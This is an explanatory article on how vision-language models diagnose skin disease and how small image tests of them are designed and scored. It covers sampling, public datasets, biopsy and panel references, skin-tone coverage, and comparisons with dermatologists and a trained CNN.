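# Vision-language models for diagnosing skin disease: testing them on small image sets and combining repeated answers by majority vote

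## What these models do with a picture of skin

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, or matches images to text descriptions. The best-known VLMs are general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Anyone can upload a photograph of a mole to one of them, ask what it is, and get the name of a disease within seconds, usually with reasons and advice. OpenAI's guide to image inputs states that the models are unsuitable for medical advice, and Anthropic's *Vision*, the equivalent guide for Claude, warns that the output is no substitute for a professional diagnosis. People ask anyway, and researchers have started to measure how often the answers are right, in many cases using sets of 30 to a few hundred pictures.

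### From pixels to a sentence

The chat assistants are generative VLMs, in which an image encoder processes the picture and a language model writes the answer. Software first cuts the photograph into small squares, which measure 28 by 28 pixels for Claude and 32 by 32 for OpenAI's newer models. If a photograph has too many squares for the model, the software shrinks it, and the picture can lose detail before the diagnosis begins. According to Anthropic, a picture of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels reaches Claude 4.7 and later models at full size, while older Claude models receive it at 1,269 by 952. This shrinks a mole 200 pixels wide to about 127 pixels, so it covers four or five squares across instead of seven. OpenAI's limits vary with the model and with a "detail" setting, so two tests on the same photographs may have given the models different versions of them.

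The encoder then turns the squares into lists of numbers that capture edges, textures and shapes. *Pre-trained multimodal large language model enhances dermatological diagnosis using SkinGPT-4* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole chain openly. In that system, a second network condenses the encoder's output, an "alignment layer" converts the result into a form that a language model can take in alongside words, and Llama-2-13b-chat, a text model, writes the diagnosis. The team trained the system first on 3,886 pictures labelled with visible signs such as crust or scale, then on 49,043 pictures labelled with diseases. In one case, a patch of sun-damaged skin, they tried each training step alone. The version trained only on signs described the patch well but called it a viral infection. The version trained only on diseases got the signs wrong too, and wrongly attributed the patch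 to excess sebum. One case proves little, but it illustrates that describing a lesion and naming it are separate skills. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini publish far less about how their models work, though the outline is presumably similar.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. The model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

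*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread across the candidates. Their worked example has four candidates with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the first stands for melanoma and the others for three harmless growths. With these scores, melanoma has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1, and 45% at 2. If the model were asked the same question about the same picture 100 times at a temperature of 1, about 36 of the answers would name something harmless. Each of the 100 answers is called a run.

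A model usually makes more than one random draw when it produces a diagnosis. If it describes the lesion before naming it, the name depends on that description, so drawing "irregular border" in one run and "even border" in another can change the rest of the answer.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, which removes the deliberate randomness but leaves some accidental variation. Computers round when they add, the rounding depends on the order of addition, and the order can depend on which other requests the server is handling in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can change which token is chosen when the top two scores nearly tie. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B in five batch arrangements without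 sampling. Four outputs matched and one diverged at the 58th token, which shows that this can happen but not how often. Providers may also replace the model behind a name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Each answer from these newer models is therefore a sample, whether or not the study design allows for it. This is why testers may ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a majority vote, which can help or harm depending on how the errors are distributed.

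### Two designs that do not write

A convolutional neural network (CNN), an older kind of image classifier, learns from labelled pictures and returns one number for each diagnosis on a fixed list. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison with a CNN trained on about 39,000 images to recognise nine classes. If such a network is shown a tenth disease, it will still choose one of the nine. But it returns practically the same numbers each time it is given the same picture, and its users can lower the threshold for "cancer" to catch more tumours, though this also causes more false alarms. A chat assistant's written answer has no such threshold to adjust.

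DermFM-Zero is a VLM that matches images to text. Yan and colleagues first trained its image encoder on more than 3 million unlabelled skin images, hiding half of each image and training the network to predict the features of the hidden half. They then trained the model on about a million images with accompanying text, to bring the numbers representing each image close to those representing its own text and far from those representing other images' text.

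The image encoder turns the new photograph into a list of numbers, the vector **u**. A text encoder does the same for several phrasings of each candidate disease, such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and the software averages these into one vector **v** per disease. It then computes the cosine similarity **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and picks the disease with the highest value. The procedure involves no random draws. Adding a disease takes a line of text, whereas a CNN would need new training. However, somebody still has to supply the list of diseases, and the model cannot generate text to explain its choice.

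Many generative VLMs contain an encoder of this type, so researchers can test it with and without the language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model, in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*. The encoder alone, used as a matcher, beat the full model by about 10 percentage points on average across four sets of skin images. So the encoder had extracted useful information that the full model failed to turn into correct answers.

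In their other experiment, they masked the lesion in 200 pictures and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. In 88% of cases the model gave one anyway, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined in 72% of cases, up from 12%. MedGemma-4B is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may well behave better. Still, the check is easy to run, and without it a fluent explanation of a lesion's "pearly" edge is poor evidence that the model used the picture.

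### Why skin is difficult

Dermatology covers more than 2,000 conditions by the count of Yan and colleagues, whose own training data reached just over 400. Many share the same few visible features: redness, scale, a bump, a brown patch. Six growths come up again and again in the tests:

- Melanoma is a cancer of the pigment cells, dangerous because it can spread early.
- Basal cell carcinoma is the commonest skin cancer, slow-growing and rarely fatal.
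- Squamous cell carcinoma is a cancer of the skin's surface cells that sometimes spreads.
- Actinic keratosis is a rough patch caused by years of sun, which can turn into squamous cell carcinoma.
- A naevus is an ordinary mole.
- Seborrhoeic keratosis is a harmless, waxy or warty growth, common in older people.

A dark seborrhoeic keratosis or an odd-looking naevus can look like a melanoma, and actinic keratosis has no sharp boundary with early squamous cell carcinoma. These confusions matter because the lesions should be managed differently. In the scheme that Yan and colleagues used to grade doctors' decisions, cutting the lesion out is the only acceptable action for a melanoma but is inappropriate for a naevus, which is best left alone. For an actinic keratosis, treating it and cutting it out score equally well. Mistaking a basal cell carcinoma for a squamous cell carcinoma therefore does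 much less harm than mistaking a melanoma for a naevus, though both errors lower a plain count of correct answers by the same amount.

To confirm a diagnosis, doctors take a biopsy, removing all or part of the lesion so a pathologist can examine it under a microscope. They can also examine the lesion without removing it by using dermoscopy, which means viewing or photographing it through an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface, such as the net-like pattern of pigment in many moles. A dermoscopic image looks very different from an ordinary clinical photograph of the same spot, and a model's accuracy on one type of image may not carry over to the other. Zhou and colleagues note that dermoscopy is often unavailable outside dermatology clinics.

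The lens's effect on human readers' accuracy is fairly well studied. *Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023*, a review of diagnosis from transmitted images, found that most research favours adding dermoscopy. In one study of 150 patients with unpigmented lesions, it raised two dermatologists' accuracy from 0.75 and 0.77 to 0.86 and 0.88. Two studies in the review found no gain, but one had only ten lesions, and in the other the patients took the images themselves, possibly without preparing the skin properly.

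Even a perfect image omits information that a diagnosis may require. *Factors Contributing to Diagnostic Discordance Between Store-and-Forward Teledermatology Consultations and In-Person Visits* examined cases in which the remote and in-person diagnoses differed. Some photographs had glare, poor focus or only part of the affected area. In other cases the remote doctor lacked the patient's history or a simple bedside test, such as a scraping for fungus. A model working from a photograph has the same limitations. Claude and GPT don't read the data embedded in an image file, so they receive the patient's age, the body site and the lesion's history only if someone types them in.

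It is harder to describe in text how a lesion feels to the touch. Salava (2026), in *The important role of palpation in the examination of solitary skin lesions*, argues that doctors can learn palpation only by practising it, not from pictures. *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies* reports interviews in which two of six treating clinicians had trouble deciding what to do from patients' images because they could not assess a lesion's texture or see how it responded as the skin moved. However, *Benefits of Teledermatology for Geriatric Patients* cites earlier work by the same team in which teledermatologists did not consider the lack of touch a major problem. Their programme sorted patients for further care, which may need only a rough answer.

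### Counting right and wrong answers

In an invented example, a test has 100 lesions, and 20 are cancers according to the reference diagnosis. This diagnosis comes from a biopsy or a panel of dermatologists and counts as correct. A model gives its three most likely diagnoses for each lesion.

| Model's answer | Cancers (20) | Benign lesions (80) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is some kind of cancer | 16 | 24 |
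| First answer is something benign | 4 | 56 |
| Exact diagnosis comes first | 10 | 45 |
| Exact diagnosis is among the first three | 15 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 56 of 80, or 70%. Top-1 accuracy is the share of all cases in which the first answer is the correct diagnosis, here 10 plus 45 out of 100, or 55%. Top-3 accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three answers, here 75%.

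Top-1 accuracy and sensitivity can diverge. The model named the wrong type of cancer for six of the 16 cancers it flagged, which lowers its top-1 accuracy but not its sensitivity. If 60 of the 100 lesions were naevi, a model that answered "naevus" to every picture would score 60% on top-1 accuracy, better than this one, while missing every cancer.

### Who is asking

A patient who shows a chatbot her own photograph may act on the answer without anyone checking it. If the model calls a melanoma harmless, she may wait months before seeing a doctor, whereas a false alarm causes worry and an unnecessary appointment. Sensitivity for cancer therefore matters most in this setting, which is also where the photographs are worst. In *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, a randomised comparison of three ways to take the photographs, diagnoses and treatment plans matched least often when patients took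 them unaided, more often when patients had help, and most often when resident doctors took them.

A general practitioner has the patient in the room, can feel the lesion and look at the rest of the skin, and wants to know whether to refer. Specificity matters nearly as much as sensitivity here, because false alarms take up clinic appointments that patients with cancer need. In a practice where 2% of suspicious spots are cancers, the invented model above would flag 16 of the 20 cancers in 1,000 spots, along with 294 harmless lesions, or about 18 false alarms for every cancer found. Sending the picture to a human expert also has drawbacks. Of the Dutch dermatologists surveyed for *An Exploration of Dutch Dermatologists' Experience and Satisfaction With Teledermatology*, 44% complained about the quality of practitioners' photographs, which were often blurry, and 76% advised physical referrals.

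A specialist who wants a second opinion already has a dermoscope, a biopsy kit and a list of possible diagnoses. Suggesting common diagnoses is of little use to her, but suggesting a rare one she had not considered might help. A model with good top-3 accuracy on hard cases could therefore be useful even if its first answer is often wrong. The dangerous error is a confident benign answer that leads her to skip a biopsy she would otherwise have taken.

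## Choosing the images and the reference diagnosis

A test of a few hundred pictures can serve only one of these users well. The patient's phone picture of a new rash and the specialist's dermoscopic image of a doubtful mole come from different collections, and doctors made the diagnoses in different ways. The choice of collection can change the score considerably. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a list of likely diagnoses on samples from three public collections. Its top-3 accuracy was 48.60% on SCIN, 42.25% on DermNet and 32.35% on Fitzpatrick17k.

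### The public collections

Researchers who study skin growths mostly start from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which hosts image sets from many hospitals. One of these is HAM10000, whose images come from a Vienna referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). The newer MILK10k pairs a dermoscopic image with an ordinary close-up of every lesion, so a tester can measure what dermoscopy adds. Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) contains only ordinary photographs, which staff at Stanford University's clinics took of lesions they were about to biopsy.

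Fitzpatrick17k and DermNet come from online atlases, which doctors use for teaching, and cover rashes and infections as well as growths. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, built Fitzpatrick17k from two atlases and had annotators add each patient's Fitzpatrick type, a scale of how skin reacts to sun, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The name "DermNet" alone doesn't identify a study's images, because two collections use it. According to *Decoding skin cancer classification*, Thomas Habif started the DermNet atlas in New Hampshire in 1998, and it has over 23,000 images. The other collection, a library of over 20,000 clinical images, belongs to the DermNet New Zealand Trust.

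SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, is the closest of these to what people send a chatbot. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) showed advertisements to American adults searching for skin complaints on their phones, and invited them to upload one to three photographs and answer questions about their symptoms. More than half of those who gave a date had noticed the problem within the past week.

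| Collection | Size | Kind of image | Source of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC Archive | 13,786 images in February 2018; has grown since | Mostly dermoscopic | Varies by set; pathology for 26% in 2018 |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 images | Dermoscopic | Pathology for 53%; otherwise follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy (a scan of living skin) |
| MILK10k | 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions | Dermoscopic and close-up pairs | Pathology for 95.7% |
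| DDI | 656 images of 570 patients | Clinic photographs | Pathology for all |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 images | Atlas photographs | Atlas labels, with no known biopsy confirmation |
| DermNet | 19,559 images, as Jiang and colleagues used it | Atlas photographs | Atlas labels |
| SCIN | 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions | Patients' own photographs | One to three dermatologists |

Image sets differ in their mix of diseases as much as in their photography. Naevi make up 6,705 of the images in HAM10000, so a model that always answered "naevus" would score 67% on a random sample, but only 14% on a sample with equal numbers from each of the seven classes. SCIN has few cases for testing cancer diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 1.35% of SCIN's conditions are malignant or premalignant, so a random sample of 200 cases would contain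 about three.

### Biopsy as the reference

Biopsy is the firmer reference standard because tissue gives a pathologist evidence that no photograph contains, but reading it still involves judgement. Tschandl and colleagues excluded cases with uncertain pathology reports, such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, since lesions that are hard to diagnose from tissue are probably also hard to diagnose from a photograph. Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) introduced an early version of DDI in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*. They kept some borderline cases and used extra laboratory stains to settle the diagnosis.

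Selection is the bigger difficulty. Doctors seldom biopsy a growth that looks harmless, so, as Daneshjou and colleagues point out, a fully biopsied set over-represents ambiguous lesions. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 benign growths, of which 950 are plainly harmless and 50 look doubtful enough to biopsy. A model that correctly calls 98% of the plainly harmless growths and 60% of the doubtful ones benign has a specificity of 96% in that clinic, but only 60% on the biopsied lesions. Both figures are correct, but a general practitioner who applies the second to her own patients will expect far too many false alarms.

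The selection of lesions can also make a model look better than it is. A melanoma that nobody suspected doesn't enter a biopsied set, or enters only later, once it has grown and looks more typical. The cancers in the set are therefore the ones that doctors noticed, and a model's sensitivity to them is weak evidence of its sensitivity to the ones that doctors overlook. *MILK10k* describes the dataset of the same name as a set of lesions suspected of being malignant, so that dataset has this limitation too.

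HAM10000 partly avoids the problem by accepting other evidence for benign lesions. Its makers counted a naevus as benign if it hadn't changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half, and they accepted some typical benign lesions when two experts independently gave the same diagnosis. One Vienna follow-up series supplies 3,720 of the 6,705 naevi, and only 1.2% of its images have a pathology report. A tester who keeps only biopsied images will therefore discard nearly all of that series. The remaining naevi will be ones that somebody chose to cut out, and specificity will probably fall for that reason alone.

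Including rare diseases can also lower a classifier's measured performance. Daneshjou and colleagues ran three older image classifiers on 440 DDI photographs. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier gives a random cancer a higher score than a random benign lesion; guessing gives 0.5. For ModelDerm, one of the three, the area was 0.60 on the whole set and 0.70 after they removed diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000. Its developers had previously reported 0.93 to 0.94 on their own test images.

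### A panel as the reference

Most rashes never reach a pathologist, so a test that includes them usually relies on dermatologists' opinions, which depend on the information available. In SCIN, a single dermatologist with the photographs alone could offer a diagnosis in only 59% of cases, while three dermatologists who also had ten pieces of information from the patient could do so in 93%. Ward and colleagues changed both the number of dermatologists and the amount of information, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

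A panel that works from photographs has the same limited view as the model. If glare hides the edge of a tumour, three dermatologists and a VLM may all call it a naevus, and the test will score the model as correct. A panel is therefore a poor reference for cancer, but it may be the best one available for common rashes, provided the testers report how often its members agree.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) measured that agreement and evaluated three VLMs by the same standard. The study needed cases labelled by three dermatologists, and the public release of SCIN has 716. All three had judged the photographs good enough to diagnose in only 318 of these.

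The released data combine the three doctors' diagnoses in one list, with a confidence from 1 to 5 beside each, without marking which doctor gave which. Dolphin and Knowles reasoned that each doctor had listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence must mark the start of the next doctor's list. For example, confidences of 4, 2, 5, 3, 4 split into (4, 2), (5, 3) and (4). They kept only the 78 cases where this rule produced exactly three lists, each with one to three diagnoses and no repeats.

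If three dermatologists each wrote a single diagnosis with a confidence of 5, the list reads 5, 5, 5, and the rule drops the case because the numbers never rise. Easy cases are the most likely to produce such lists. Dolphin and Knowles found that the 78 cases they kept had more diagnoses per case, lower confidence and less agreement than the 240 they excluded. Their absolute scores therefore describe performance on hard cases, and both the doctors and the models would presumably do better on ordinary ones. The rule can also credit a diagnosis to the wrong doctor.

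### How the measure decides the verdict

To compare a model with a dermatologist fairly, Dolphin and Knowles used a leave-one-out method. They excluded one of the three dermatologists, used the other two's diagnoses as the reference, and scored both the excluded dermatologist and the model against it. They repeated this for each dermatologist, which gave 3 × 78 = 234 comparisons. If the excluded dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, they cut the model's list to two.

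To combine the two remaining lists into one reference, each dermatologist's first diagnosis gets a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, and the weights for each diagnosis are added up. If one dermatologist wrote "eczema, contact dermatitis" and the other "contact dermatitis, ringworm", contact dermatitis gets 1½, eczema 1 and ringworm ½, so the pair's top diagnosis is contact dermatitis. If the dermatologist who was left out wrote only "eczema", she agrees with the pair when agreement means naming a diagnosis on either list, but not when it means naming a diagnosis on both lists or the pair's top diagnosis.

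These are the results when the models received only the photographs:

| Measure | Absent dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
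| First diagnosis is the pair's top diagnosis | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

How Gemini compares with dermatologists depends on the measure. It was ahead by one comparison out of 234 on the strictest measure (bottom row) and behind by 14, or six points, on the loosest (top row). The sample of 78 cases is too small to draw firm conclusions from either gap.

The dermatologists and the model scored about the same on the strict measures partly because of how those measures work. When the two colleagues' lists have nothing in common, no answer can be on both, so the dermatologist and the model both score zero. When the colleagues put different diagnoses first and neither mentions the other's, the two diagnoses can tie for the top, and the "correct" one depends on how the software breaks ties. Disagreement within the panel therefore lowers everyone's scores and brings them closer together.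 The loose measures leave more room for a real difference to appear, and the dermatologists scored higher on them. A score of 28.6% means that on difficult photographs dermatologists' first choice often differs from their colleagues', not that they are wrong 71% of the time.

The comparison may have put the models at a disadvantage, because SCIN's dermatologists could read what the patient had reported, whereas the models in the table saw only pictures. Dolphin and Knowles repeated the test with the patient's age, symptoms, affected body part and other details added. Claude improved on all four measures, reaching 64.1% on the loosest measure, while Gemini got worse on all four and fell to 64.5% on that measure. GPT-4o-mini improved on three. Because the effect differed between models, there is no simple way to correct the scores for the missing information.

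All three models were low- or mid-priced, and the cheapest, at about half a US cent per case, gave the best result. Dolphin and Knowles left out the three companies' flagship models because of cost and access, so their results can't show the best that VLMs could do even at the time.

The models also lost points for wording. SCIN's public release has 370 disease categories, and the models answered in free text. Software matched each answer to a category using synonyms and similar spellings, and any answer it couldn't match counted as wrong. It matched every answer from Gemini and GPT-4o-mini but only 89.4% of Claude's, which tended to be more specific. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that the unmatched answers lowered Claude's score on the strictest measure by about five points. Without that loss, Claude would have scored about 27%, two points behind Gemini instead of seven. Close answers also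 got no credit. SCIN lists ringworm of the body and of the foot separately, so a model that recognised the fungus but picked the wrong site scored the same as one that answered psoriasis.

### Images the model may have seen before

If a VLM's training data included a test image with its diagnosis, a correct answer may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training data for a tester to rule this out, and public image collections have been online for years. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this risk as one reason for building a test from rare diseases instead of common ones. But they drew their 6,354 cases from openly licensed journal reports, which may also be in a model's training data.

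Overlap is easier to trace with specialised VLMs, because their makers often say which public sets they used. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 public sets, holding 1.1 million images, by putting every image through encoders and measuring how close the sets lay to one another. Several pairs were nearly identical, including Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP, a captioned set. A team that trains a model on SkinCAP and tests it on Fitzpatrick17k may believe the test is external when much of the material is the same. Gröger and colleagues suspect that many published "external" results have this problem, though closeness between two sets doesn't prove that a given study reused its training images.

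Two collections offer some help in avoiding images that a model saw in training. Before releasing SCIN, Ward and colleagues ran a reverse image search and removed photographs that already had near-identical copies on the web. The remaining images were therefore new to any model trained before 2024, but later models may have seen them. MILK10k's records identify lesions that already had a dermoscopic image in the ISIC Archive, so a tester can drop those or compare accuracy on the older and newer lesions. If accuracy is much higher on the older ones, the model plausibly remembers them. ISIC also runs a separate MILK10k benchmark of 479 lesions as a live challenge. The surest protection is to use photographs that have never been online, which usually means working with a clinic.

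### Duplicates and wrong labels

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that the 10,015 images in HAM10000 show only 7,470 lesions, some photographed up to six times. This is a serious problem for training, because pictures of one lesion can end up in both the training and the test sets. It matters less for a small VLM test. Based on their counts, a random sample of 200 images would contain one or two pairs showing the same lesion. A tester can avoid these by taking one image per lesion identifier, although the team found 18 more pairs that showed the same lesion under different identifiers.

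Fitzpatrick17k has worse problems. Software found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses, so a model that gave both the same diagnosis could be marked right on only one. The collection also contains X-rays and pictures of plants and animals.

A dermatologist who checked 504 randomly chosen images for Groh and colleagues judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease and 3.4% wrongly labelled. Most of the others could have been the labelled disease, but the photograph wasn't enough to be sure. In a test of 100 such images, about three labels would be wrong, and a good dermatologist couldn't be sure of about 25 more from the photograph. A model could therefore score 100% only through luck or memorization, and 70% might be an excellent score.

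A dermatologist can first screen the images and remove the mislabelled ones. Removing the unclear ones too makes the test tidier, but it is more questionable because patients will still send unclear pictures.

### Coverage of dark skin

Gröger and colleagues estimate that Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI account for 5.8% of the images in public collections but 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children account for 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of the visits. Few images came with a recorded skin type, so the team trained software to infer it. The skin-type gap is far too wide for the software's errors to explain.

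The individual collections offer little material on dark skin. Fitzpatrick17k has 2,168 images of types V and VI, and only about 200 of them show malignant lesions. Type VI makes up 0.57% of SCIN, about 60 images. DDI was built to fill this gap. For each biopsied lesion on dark skin, its creators looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. Stanford later added DDI-2, with 665 photographs of 550 Asian patients, a group missing from the first set.

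Matching the diagnoses matters because some diseases in these collections appear mostly on one kind of skin. In Fitzpatrick17k, the average skin type ranges from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaly rash. If a model does worse on type VI there, the cause may be the skin tone or the mix of diseases.

Recent results for VLMs differ on which skin type is hardest for models. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compared models by their accuracy on the skin type each handled worst, using the ten most common diseases in Fitzpatrick17k. MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med 9.8%, both on type VI. SkinGPT-R1, which the paper introduces, scored 41.4%, and its worst group was type I, the palest. On DDI its worst-group score fell to 7.1%, which is too low to be useful to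 a patient, though LLaVA-Med scored only 1.4%. Worst-group scores exaggerate differences between skin types, because scores for the smallest groups vary most by chance and the measure takes the lowest score.

*Skin-R1* (2025) found smaller differences between skin types for another specialised VLM on part of Fitzpatrick17k. Accuracy was 53%, 46%, 55%, 54%, 49% and 48% for types I to VI, with the lowest for type II. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reported that SkinGPT-4 did worse on darker skin and that retraining helped, with scores of 0.90 for types V and VI on a fairness measure called demographic parity. That measure compares how often a model gives a particular answer to each group, so a model can score well and still be wrong more often about one group.

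*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier studies of AI for skin lesions in general and found that the area under the curve was 0.07 lower on darker skin. A similar gap in VLMs would not be surprising, but the VLM results above come from small or specialised models, so they don't show how large the gap is for the leading commercial ones.

The labels are also uncertain. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, the later DDI paper, found that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin. A panel's errors will therefore be concentrated on dark skin, where a tester is looking for the model's errors. This is a strong reason to insist on biopsies when comparing accuracy on cancers by skin tone. Skin type is hard to label too. The annotators of Fitzpatrick17k matched a dermatologist's exact type between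 25% and 59% of the time, depending on the type, and came within one step for at least 71% of images, so comparing types I–II with V–VI is safer than comparing all six.

### A checklist for an image set

These questions apply both to planning a small test and to reading somebody else's:

- Whose pictures are these? Dermoscopic images from a referral centre can't show how a chatbot will do with phone photographs, or the reverse.
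- How did the testers pick the cases: at random, in equal numbers per disease, or by hand? If by hand, did they favour textbook examples?
- What would a model score by always naming the commonest diagnosis in the set?
- Does every cancer have a pathology report? If the benign lesions have one too, expect specificity to look worse than it would in general practice.
- If a panel supplied the diagnoses, how many doctors saw each case, what did they know besides the picture, and how often did they agree? Without a human agreement rate, a score of 50% is impossible to judge.
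- How many cases did the testers drop on the way to the final set, and were those easier or harder than the ones they kept?
- When did the images first appear online, and had the model's training ended by then?
- Did the testers keep one case per lesion, and did a dermatologist look at each picture beside its label?
- What happened to answers that fitted no category on the list?
- How many cases show type V or VI skin, how many of those are cancers, and do the lighter-skinned cases have the same diagnoses? With ten such cases, the honest report is that the test didn't measure performance on dark skin.

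## Putting the question and scoring the answer

Two testers with the same photographs and the same model can report very different scores, depending on what they give the model besides the picture, which answers they allow, and which they count as correct. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, showed 200 lesions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable VLMs of October 2026, and to a small CNN he had trained himself. The CNN won by a wide margin, but the conclusions we can draw about VLMs depend on how he put the question and scored the answers.

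### Lynch's test

Lynch, a dermatologist, drew the lesions at random from MILK10k, with a set number for each of six diagnoses. Each lesion came with a close-up photograph, a dermoscopic image and a pathologist's diagnosis. Half of the lesions needed treatment or follow-up, and the rest were harmless naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses.

Both VLMs ran at default settings and received only the two images and the same prompt. Lynch asked each model to pick one of the six diagnoses or answer "unsure", name a runner-up, and state its confidence. Each also judged whether a clinician could safely discharge the lesion without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. Neither model refused a case.

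The CNN was Inception v3, which Google published in 2015. Lynch took a version already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on 68,011 dermoscopic and clinical images from the ISIC Archive, which took about twenty minutes on one graphics chip. Before training, he removed the 200 test lesions and every other photograph of the same lesions or patients. The network scored both images of each test lesion, and Lynch combined the scores, giving most of the weight to the dermoscopic one.

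These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Lesion type | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Naevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All, first choice | 200 | 84 (42.0%) | 85 (42.5%) | 125 (62.5%) |
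| All, first or second choice | 200 | 134 (67.0%) | 138 (69.0%) | 173 (86.5%) |

The one-lesion difference between the two VLMs is not meaningful, but the CNN's lead of 40 is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, a model that answered "naevus" every time would have got 50 right.

GPT-6 Astra correctly identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave that diagnosis for 75 lesions, so only one in three of those answers was right. Of the 50 lesions it wrongly labelled basal cell carcinoma, 14 were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 overused actinic keratosis, which it gave as the diagnosis for 53 lesions when only 20 had the disease, and 12 of the 53 answers were right. Counts of correct answers by disease don't show this overuse, so a tester should also publish a confusion matrix, which is the full grid of true diagnoses against the answers given.

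The mix of lesions affects the totals too. If each of the six diagnoses counted equally, GPT-6 Astra would score 47% instead of 42%, because the two harmless growths make up half the set and the model did badly on both. Claude Fable 5.1 would score 44%, and the CNN's score would stay at 62%.

### Was it a fair contest?

The CNN had an advantage because its training images came from the same archive as the test images, and presumably included other MILK10k lesions from the same clinics and cameras. The VLMs had no such task-specific training, although their general training may have included some ISIC images. Someone who wants to sort dermoscopic images like these can reasonably conclude that a small trained network is the better tool, but not that VLMs are incapable of the task.

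Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of MedGemma on 5,154 cases from DermCase, their test of rare skin diseases, and tested them on 771 others. Accuracy rose by 152% for MedGemma-4B and by 53% for the larger MedGemma-27B. These gains are relative to a low baseline, but a VLM fine-tuned on Lynch's 68,011 images might well close some of the gap.

The CNN's advantage may also shrink on photographs from other sources. The older classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on Stanford's clinic images did much worse there than on their developers' own test sets. But Lynch deliberately chose a network that was not state of the art, so a better one might have had a larger advantage.

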